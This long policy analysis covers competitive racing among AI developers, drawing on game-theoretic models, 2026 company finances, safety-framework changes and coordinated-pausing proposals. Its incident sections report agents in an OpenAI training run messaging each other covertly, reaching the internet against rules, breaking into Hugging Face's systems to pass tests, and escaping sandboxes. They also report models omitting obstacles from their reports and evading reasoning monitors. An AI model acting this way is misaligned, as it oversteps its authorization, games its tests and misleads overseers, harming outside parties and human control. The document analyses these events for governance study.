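If *π* = 0.8, *I* = 10 and *D* = 1,000, each developer will rush to deploy once the prize exceeds 12.5, but the one that deploys can expect to gain only if the prize exceeds 262.5. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If *D* rises to 10,000, the threshold for rushing stays at 12.5, while the break-even prize rises to 2,512.5.

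Fear can even speed up deployment. Suppose a developer thinks its own deployment would be safe with probability 0.8 and its rival's with probability 0.7. Going first then reduces the expected loss by 0.1 × *D*, which is 100 in the first example and more than the cost of deployment, so the developer would go first even if there were no prize. This helps explain how people who sincerely fear AI can end up building it, since many of them presumably consider themselves more careful than their competitors. The same reasoning would favour holding back if a developer trusted its rival to be more careful.

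### Why the three papers disagree

The main disagreement is over what happens when one side waits. In the suicide-region model, the rival deploys anyway, with the same chance of disaster, so waiting doesn't reduce the danger. In Roussel and colleagues' model, waiting reduces the danger even if the rival doesn't reciprocate. When two equal states both race under the conditions in the first row of the table, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. If one pauses, it still has an 18% chance of winning safely, and the chance of catastrophe falls to about 12.3%. A state that considers catastrophe bad enough will accept a likely defeat for that reduction. Katzke and Futerman assume, more hopefully, that verified restraint can keep either side from building the system.

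The suicide-region paper contrasts its result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the research organisation RAND, in which restraint becomes stable once the harm from a misaligned AI would exceed the advantage of being first. Players in the RAND model decide whether to cooperate before the race begins, whereas in the suicide-region model the race is already under way and each side takes the other's acceleration as given.

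The bleak result is strongest in the last days of a race, when a rival has a dangerous system ready and will use it. It poorly describes decisions made years earlier, when slowing down might still persuade a rival to do the same. It also depends on the winner taking nearly everything, because neither side would gain by going first if they shared the prize equally.

### Does it help to see what a rival is doing?

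Pacing works in the two-firm model because each firm sees immediately when the other speeds up. Real companies use new models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh solved a version in which a new model brings profit, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after a lag of *L* years. A firm that secretly races builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival can respond, and then keeps it.

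With the earlier numbers (*α* = 0.3 and *β* = 0.2), pacing is sustainable with a lag of up to about 5.8 years if the hazard is 0.10, and up to about one year if it is 0.06. At 0.05, any lag makes pacing unsustainable. If the hazard is above the upper cut-off, pacing is sustainable with a lag of any length. Secrecy therefore does the most harm when the risk is barely large enough to support restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, for instance by letting an outside evaluator of AI models, such as METR, track it.

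This seems to conflict with the models of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman and of Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, in which learning that a rival is close can lead to more risk-taking. Much of the conflict comes from timing. In both models, each side chooses its level of safety once. Learning a rival's position can change that choice, but no side can respond afterwards if a rival cuts corners. In the two-firm model, the firms keep making choices indefinitely, and information is useful because it lets a firm respond to a rival's acceleration by speeding up too. Expecting that response deters the rival from accelerating in the first place.

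Evidence of a rival's conduct, such as proof that it has slowed down, supports cooperation, but evidence of its position in the race may encourage competitors to speed up. A single inspection could easily reveal both. Suppose an inspector reports that a rival has slowed its training but is only a few weeks behind. The leader learns that the rival is cooperating, and also that a small amount of cheating could decide the race.

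*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that monitoring will have different effects at different stages. As long as monitoring shows that the laggard is years from a usable system, the leader can take its time. When it shows that the leader is about to deploy, the laggard may rush out an unsafe system first. This "breakout" problem resembles what Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found, and it again depends on a winner-takes-all prize.

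Quicker information can also backfire when trust is low, but it helps in Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, where a firm that stops can never restart and the risk comes only from pushing the frontier forward. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the point at which continuing would no longer be worthwhile even against a rival that had already stopped. If firms learn this too slowly, racing forever can be an equilibrium, because a firm that stops first may fall behind and remain exposed to the risk for a long time before its rival responds.

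They then let each firm suspect that its rival might never stop, whatever the circumstances. In one example, each firm sees only about an 8% chance that the other would ever stop. Restraint is possible with so little trust because the assumed hazard is very high. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive on average, one possible equilibrium is that both firms stop immediately. If the average delay is between 0.56 and 2.3, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. Below 0.56, stopping first and waiting for the rival to follow becomes worthwhile.

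In the middle range, faster news means a firm loses less by racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. Both firms then wait for proof that never comes. This temptation should be weaker when firms can resume after a pause, since a firm that holds back first and gets no response has lost less. Still, the example suggests that better monitoring does not always improve safety. If rivals hardly trust each other, somewhat better detection could be worse than none, and only fast detection would help.

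### How large is the risk, and who believes in it?

In most of these models, restraint becomes possible once the shared risk is large enough, but the risk required depends on how much the rivals stand to gain. In the two-firm model, the hazard needed to sustain pacing rises in proportion to *α* − *β*, the growth in profits when both firms race, so a more profitable technology must be more dangerous before its makers slow down voluntarily. With *α* − *β* = 0.1 and *g* = 0.5, the required hazard was 0.05. If *α* − *β* were 0.4, which would require a discount rate above 0.4 for the values to be finite, the required hazard would be 0.20, or about an 18% chance of disaster every year.

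The players' behaviour depends on the risk they believe they face. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as costly, which would make a moratorium more plausible. Their evidence, from 2023 to 2025, includes an open letter for a six-month pause with more than 30,000 signatures, a declaration on AI risk by 28 countries at Bletchley Park in Britain, and new government institutes for AI safety. Two of the team work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter and campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

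This evidence shows that the concern has spread, but not what governments would give up because of it. Signing a declaration and funding an institute are small sacrifices compared with forgoing a technology that might decide the balance of power. Some of the policies were also easy to reverse. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the cited examples, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

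Mutual restraint also requires both firms to believe in the risk. Fudenberg and Koh assume that both know the hazard. Suppose instead that one firm believes it is 0.02 and the other believes it is 0.10. If the firms start level, the less worried one prefers to race. The more worried firm can't reduce the danger by slowing down alone, because the danger depends on the more capable firm and its rival will keep advancing. It would only give up profit, so it races too, even if its estimate is correct.

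Experts do disagree on this scale. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The rest gave a lower chance.

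## How strong is commercial pressure, and has it weakened caution?

In Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model, how dangerous AI must be before firms pace rather than race depends on the profits from racing. If the same is true of real AI companies, the size of those profits matters. Nobody can observe these companies' future profits, but their accounts show how fast their business is growing and how much they have committed to spend in the hope that it will keep growing.

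### Revenue, commitments and share prices

*Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. OpenAI is still private, so most of its figures come from reporters' anonymous sources. The table takes OpenAI's revenue from Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) and its losses from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

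| July to September 2026 | OpenAI (unnamed sources) | Anthropic (company figures) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | About $17 billion |
| Growth on the previous quarter | Nearly 50% | About 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion | $567 million |

The two companies have historically calculated revenue differently, so the first row is only a rough comparison. Later reports on OpenAI are less favourable. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), a source told Reuters in October that OpenAI's annualised revenue (a year's sales at the current pace) had reached $50 billion and that the company projected $70 billion by the end of the year. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that the figure was still $50 billion at the end of November and that quarterly performance was nearly 20% below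 OpenAI's projections. To reach $70 billion on time, OpenAI's annualised revenue would need to grow by 40% in December.

Anthropic's spending commitments are larger than its revenue. The company filed a prospectus in October before selling shares to the public. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on it, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. These include at least $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, which also develops its own AI models. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), Anthropic expects to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month from December. That is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter.

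Anthropic isn't short of cash, however. Mowshowitz calculates that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, and that its operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. (Its reported net loss of $80.7 billion for those months came mostly from an accounting rule. Anthropic had issued notes that convert into shares, and when its value rose, so did the liability on its books.)

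Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after the company and some existing shareholders sold $81.3 billion of stock in the largest initial public offering on record. The offering price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. Seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, and the rest went to AMD, Microsoft, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC. Several of these investors sell chips or cloud services that Anthropic needs, so they can profit from its expansion as both shareholders and suppliers. OpenAI has put off its own listing until 2027 and is raising money privately at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

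### How the money affects a release

AI companies face commercial pressure because customers can switch to a better model, shifting revenue within months. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to the poor reception of some of its models and the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Bloomberg attributes OpenAI's recovery to competitive new models, aggressive price cuts and a focus on AI agents. A company that delays a release for more testing therefore risks losing customers.

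In the two-firm model, this damage to a rival's profits (*β*) can trap both firms in a race. But each company's revenue grew by nearly half in the same quarter, so neither was growing only at the other's expense. In a market still growing this fast, a few weeks' delay reduces a company's growth somewhat but probably doesn't threaten its survival.

Fixed costs add to the pressure. Anthropic's customers mostly pay for what they use, but many of its infrastructure costs stay the same regardless of usage. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports the prospectus's warning that slower growth could leave the company short of cash and increase the risk of default. A developer that pauses training can keep some of its chips from sitting idle by using them to serve customers, but this doesn't help if customers are leaving because its newest model is late.

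OpenAI depends more on investors. It had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion, so it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in and needed outside funding to cover the difference. Sources told Reuters that it was hurrying to secure investor commitments before Anthropic's listing. A strong new model is the most convincing thing a company can show investors at such a time, and delaying its release would be awkward to explain to them.

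Investors have less formal control over these decisions than you might expect from the sums they invested. The shares that the seven technology companies bought generally carry no votes. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as leaving Anthropic largely under its founders' control, through a special class of share, for as long as enough of them stay. But the seven founders together hold about 10% of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, or more than $20 billion each on average. Thousands of current and former employees also became millionaires on paper. So the people who decide whether a model is ready have a great deal of their own wealth tied to the share price. They may still choose well, but caution can cost them money.

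The wider stock market has a more indirect effect. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market is "tied to the AI narrative", though the phrase is loose and the figure depends on which companies one counts. A general fall in share prices quickly changes the terms on which a developer can raise money. When the Nasdaq 100 index dropped 6.4% on 5 November, prospective buyers who had been valuing Anthropic at $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion began to discuss $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. A developer that announced a long pause might itself set off such a fall, but none has tried it, so the size of the effect is a guess.

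### Safety rules that depend on rivals

None of this shows that developers have become less careful. The clearest evidence that some have is in their own safety rules, where they gave competition as a reason.

OpenAI revised its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. The new version allows it to adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

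The argument for the clause is reasonable when the risk is misuse. If criminals can already use an unprotected model of equal ability, strict safeguards on a second model prevent little additional crime and mostly inconvenience honest customers. The argument is much weaker for loss of control. A rival's badly contained system doesn't make OpenAI's system any less likely to escape, and two poorly guarded systems are more dangerous than one. The clause also resembles the ratchet in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, since the least careful developer can lower the standard for the others. OpenAI's conditions limit how far it may follow, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

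Anthropic went further in February 2026, when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the earlier versions' pledge to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Anthropic no longer promises to stop when it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. It promised instead to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safeguards.

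This is close to what the Armstrong model predicts, which is that how cautious a leader can be depends on the size of its lead. One can defend the change as honest, since a promise that a company would break under pressure protects nobody and may falsely reassure people. But every developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can use the same argument, so all of them could justify continuing. The same reasoning appears in the prospectus. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever others do, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. He also reports that Anthropic says it will lose to rivals unless it can use AI to automate the development of better AI.

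Reports of shortened testing support the same conclusion, though they are older and less certain. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. The sources blamed competition. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Both explanations could be true. Automation can shorten a test without weakening it, but some dangers take time to find. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

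### The Hugging Face attack

The best evidence against the view that commercial pressure has weakened caution is that developers voluntarily stopped some work in 2026, though the first pause came late.

On 12 May, an agent in an OpenAI training run left a note for other agents on an internal server that supplied software packages, although the agents were supposed to work separately. Two weeks later, an agent used the same server to reach the internet, which was also forbidden. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. But the leaders who dealt with the server's failure in early July did not know that agents were using it to leave each other messages. Staff blocked one known weakness, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the server, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests.

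By 8 July the agents had rebuilt their message board and found another way to the internet. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face's systems, mainly to look for a way to pass their tests. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July. The company traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced its involvement on 21 July.

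OpenAI already had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but it had not applied it to these tests. It later estimated that the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI estimates that such monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored activity uses, which gives any company a reason to limit it. But OpenAI does not say in its account that this is why it had not applied the system to these tests, and an organisation without rivals could also overlook a warning or fail to pass it on.

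### The pauses and the shelved model

After tracing the attack, OpenAI stopped any frontier-model work in its research clusters that could run code or reach the internet, and then restarted it piece by piece. It also interrupted reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. On 7 August it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and this added to the reasons for delay. The main measures and their endings were:

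| What OpenAI held back | What came before | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face attack | Resumed after two weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The attack, and signs that Astra might be Critical | Restarted on 28 August |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | A research model's escape to the internet in September | Resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
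| GPT-6.1 Astra | Doubts about the model's behaviour | Replaced by GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

Anthropic's models had also reached outside systems without permission during tests, and it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer.

The September pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI used the time to cut its research environments off from the internet, then had teams of agents try to break out. In a statement quoted in ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI said the agents had found previously unknown software flaws, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. It repaired the weaknesses before training resumed. It also said it had found no route to the internet that agents could easily exploit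 while hiding from its monitors.

Outsiders can't yet confirm how well the repairs worked. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, had found several further vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published in October. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

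OpenAI announced in late September that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. This is a stronger case of restraint than the training pauses, because the problem was the model's general behaviour and OpenAI gave up a product that was nearly ready to sell.

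The replacement came less than two months later, with mixed safety results. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend). But they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, which sounds much like one of OpenAI's complaints about GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra was also better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, and it showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested.

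OpenAI also rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, making it the company's first publicly released model with that rating. OpenAI says it applied its strongest safeguards yet. Mowshowitz praises the company for admitting the rating but doubts that the safeguards would be enough when they were most needed. He also takes similar scores on a more capable model as a sign that safety is losing ground. The published results don't show how GPT-6.1 did on the same tests, so readers can't tell how much of the original problem OpenAI fixed.

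### Can a company stop alone?

A company can voluntarily slow down for a few weeks despite commercial pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic both acted without waiting for a law or a treaty, and OpenAI said that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Only eleven weeks passed between Astra's Critical rating and the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. When companies replace their best models this often, even a two-week pause uses up a noticeable part of a product's life.

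Developers also sometimes stop before an accident happens. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's release because its own evaluations suggested a dangerous capability, which is how a frontier safety framework is supposed to work. The decision on GPT-6.1 was also based on the model's behavior, although it came only days after the September escape.

The pauses are weaker evidence that a company would stop for long, or for the sake of other people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had also overloaded one of OpenAI's own servers and taken full control of one of its research clusters. Any company would want to fix security that bad, whatever it thought about the public interest. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training in August and resumed its largest run less than six weeks after it traced the attack. It aimed to make its training environments secure enough to continue, which is a much smaller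 step than waiting until researchers can guarantee that a more capable model will behave.

The financial cost of stopping is hard to see in the figures. OpenAI's quarterly revenue first reached $10 billion in the same quarter that it paused training twice. A company can keep selling its existing models while it stops training new ones, so the loss comes later, when the next model is late. Annualised revenue was then flat in October and November, and for most of that time OpenAI had no replacement for the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Caution may have cost it sales, but other explanations fit equally well, including OpenAI's price cuts and projections that were too optimistic to begin with.

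Weaker finances do not always mean less restraint. OpenAI needed outside money far more than Anthropic did, yet it paused its frontier training twice and scrapped a flagship model while it was looking for investors.

### Commercial reasons to be careful

Competition can also reward caution when it prevents faults that customers care about. A bank or law firm that lets an AI agent work in its systems wants the agent to follow instructions and report honestly on what it did. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for reasons that could have concerned a customer as much as a safety researcher.

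Customers don't want every form of caution, though. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* that the extra checks might interrupt legitimate work, even work that seemed unrelated to cybersecurity. If a monitor stopped a task in ChatGPT, OpenAI might ask the user to review it and continue, but the task would end for businesses that used the model through their own software. OpenAI accepted these interruptions at launch and said it would try to reduce them. A rival with looser checks could advertise that it doesn't interrupt customers' work.

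Legal liability gives developers another reason to take care. Moran notes that a coalition of advocacy organisations is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that the companies knowingly built models capable of causing catastrophic harm. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause. How much liability affects Anthropic's decisions depends on whether such suits succeed, and damages do little to deter a company if the harm would exceed what it could pay.

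A careful AI company's reputation can suffer from a rival's accident, because the public may not distinguish between AI companies. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident "involving any frontier AI" could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation. Suppose an accident at one of five equal companies would cost the industry 100 in lost business, shared evenly. That company would save itself only 20 by preventing the accident, so it would spend less on precautions than the industry as a whole would want. Each company also has reason to want its rivals to be careful, which may explain some of the industry's interest in common rules.

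The length of these warnings is a poor measure of a company's concern, since companies routinely list everything that might go wrong, partly to protect themselves if shareholders sue. Anthropic devoted 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX, which also went public in 2026, devoted 38 of more than 250. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School quoted by CBS News, was more troubled by the combination of the warnings with the business plan. He said Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability "could outpace safety".

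### Could anyone prove that competition was the cause?

To show that competition made a company less careful on a particular occasion, one would need to know what it would have done without rivals, and nobody can test that. Carelessness alone is not enough evidence, because even a monopolist would want revenue sooner rather than later, would let other people bear some of the harms it caused, and would sometimes misjudge a risk.

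The public record doesn't settle whether OpenAI rushed the release of GPT-6.2 Astra because of competition. The release came two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, while OpenAI was raising money and reportedly falling short of its sales projections. This suggests competitive pressure, but the timing could be a coincidence, since OpenAI releases models often and had released a cheaper one, GPT-6.1 Terra, only the month before. OpenAI had also spent nearly two months on a replacement for a model it could have sold in October, which could be seen as a delay rather than a rush.

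Employees are better placed to judge because they see decisions from the inside. More than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", stating that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down by itself. However, people who sign a petition are not a random sample of staff, and the petition describes a general pressure, not what happened with any one model.

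Internal records would be more useful. Dated plans and messages would show, for example, whether a company cut planned testing from six weeks to two on the day a rival announced a launch. Developers rarely publish such records, and when they describe an incident, they tend to focus on the faults they have since fixed.

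## Can companies slow down together without being compelled?

If no company can afford to slow down alone, several could agree to slow down at the same time. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, worked out how such an agreement might operate. They were researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or helping to design a biological weapon.
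2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. The developer also holds back similar models, restricts access to any it has already released, and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and hold back their own similar models and related research.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed, and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

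Under this scheme, companies stop only when a test finds a danger, and again each time another test does, whereas a general moratorium would stop everyone at once. If a Critical rating for cybersecurity counted as a failure, Anthropic and Google would have had to hold back any similar models of their own when OpenAI gave Astra that rating in September 2026.

Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But Alaga and Schuett leave open how dangerous a capability must be to require a pause, and how similar a rival's model must be before the rival has to pause too. Companies would fight hardest over these points, since a pause could cost them billions of dollars.

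### Who would start and end a pause?

Alaga and Schuett compare four versions of the scheme:

| Version | Who tests the models | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, through a contract | The developers together |
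| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest version to start because it is close to what companies already do, but Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the other versions. Public pressure may be weaker than the pull of money or prestige, and a company that tests its own models can run the tests so that the results stay below the danger threshold.

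A contract adds a penalty for racing, though a company could still decide to pay it and carry on. In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report, a company gains 1 by racing, whatever its rival does. If the other companies catch a company that breaks the contract with probability *q* and charge it a penalty *F*, caution is the better choice when *qF* is greater than 1. If *q* is 25%, the penalty would have to exceed 4, which is the full amount a company earns by racing alone.

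The penalty also makes it risky for a company to sign before its rivals do. If it keeps its promise while an outsider races, it gets 1, but it would have got 2 by staying out and racing too. Alaga and Schuett doubt that developers would sign a binding contract at all.

They think a mutual auditor is the most promising version. It would apply the same tests to every company, would probably be less biased than a developer, and could see enough of each company's work to check that a pause was real. In 2023 they knew of only one organisation that could do the job, ARC Evals (now METR). Companies might prefer to choose among several auditors, but a company that was behind could then look for a failed test that would trigger a pause and let it catch up.

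### What companies promised in 2026

The July petition "Pacing the Frontier" came closest to a common statement by the people who build frontier models. Its 1,224 signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that both companies and countries were under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the means to slow down together.

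Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic (about 9.8% of its staff listed on LinkedIn), 350 from OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 from Google (1.9%). Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but xAI was missing. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Axios reports that OpenAI helped shape its wording.

The petition doesn't bind any company, and it is deliberately vague about the danger. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, complained that readers would think of ordinary security problems even though many signatories feared human extinction. Mowshowitz thinks the vagueness was right because it let people who disagree about the risk support the same preparations.

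*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 12 September 2026) proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

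Amodei does not want to halt training. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that one possibility he raised is checkpoints, where a model that reached a certain capability could go further only with evidence of specific safety properties. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers of later ones. Now, he argues, an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

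Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and said his company would admit embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk also supported Amodei, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he doubted research would slow and thought companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities would reduce misuse by customers but do little about models that escape from a developer's own tests, as OpenAI's had done in July.

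The companies made a broader promise on 29 September, when the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four "layers of controls and audits". Each company would:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and make sure they do not hack other systems
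- have an internal team check that these controls work
- work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing all this

Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), but it creates no new legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly to work out standards. Until those standards exist, two companies could keep the same promise with very different amounts of effort.

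None of the four layers limits how fast a company may go or requires it to stop when a rival finds something dangerous. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Under the accord, the steps could later become law.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic had carried out part of its promise by 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, but it cannot veto what they publish about risks, incidents and its practices. METR can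 publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they worried about trade secrets. In December, Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that it was good that the companies were admitting evaluators, but that they were not giving them the full access they had promised.

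METR's team is also very small for the job. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but Krell objected that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of experience to draw on. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators, whereas regulators choose the examiners for banks.

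METR can inspect a company and publish its findings, but a mutual auditor would also need the power to start and end a pause and to warn other companies. The power to warn others could be hard to get. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its model architecture partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the embedded team sees. An auditor would be useful for a coordinated pause because it works for several rivals, but that also makes each company reluctant to open its files.

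### Could a company cheat?

A company could sign an agreement and then secretly use a powerful new model in its own research. This is the danger in the formal models where rivals see each other's progress late. An inspector would have a lot to check, as Anthropic's latest promises show. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* notes that he recommended waiting 60 to 90 days.

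Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus about a delay of more than a month, so it is unlikely to have invented the story, but it alone decides when the work is good enough to resume. METR's staff might be able to check the dates from inside.

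The 14-day rule would be harder to police because it exempts research on safety, alignment and security. If a new model finds an error in Anthropic's training software, fixing it could make the next model both safer and more capable. An evaluator would have to determine whether the work took place and also judge what it was for.

The rule may also be too weak to matter much even if Anthropic follows it perfectly. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes for the sake of argument that it would take six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level of capability once AI improves itself. Waiting 14 days each time would add at most 84 days. Waiting 60 to 90 days would add about 12 to 18 months, which is closer to the year or two that Amodei said could make a large difference. But waiting that long by itself would be a much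 greater commercial risk for Anthropic.

### Competition law

An agreement strong enough to slow the industry might be illegal. In the United States, the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn a plain agreement among competitors to limit output, whatever their motives. They could see a joint promise to delay new models as that kind of agreement. Safety is not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that price competition would endanger the public.

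A shared safety test is easier to defend than a shared limit on the pace of development, because companies can still compete to pass the test sooner. This may be one reason they have found it easier to promise audits than delays.

Alaga and Schuett suggest that each company could sign a separate agreement with a third party, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum could make pausing a condition of membership. They imagine this would avoid the legal problem, though they say they are not experts in competition law. It might not, because courts can treat separate contracts with one intermediary as a single agreement if each company signs on the understanding that its rivals will do the same, and a coordinated pause depends on that understanding.

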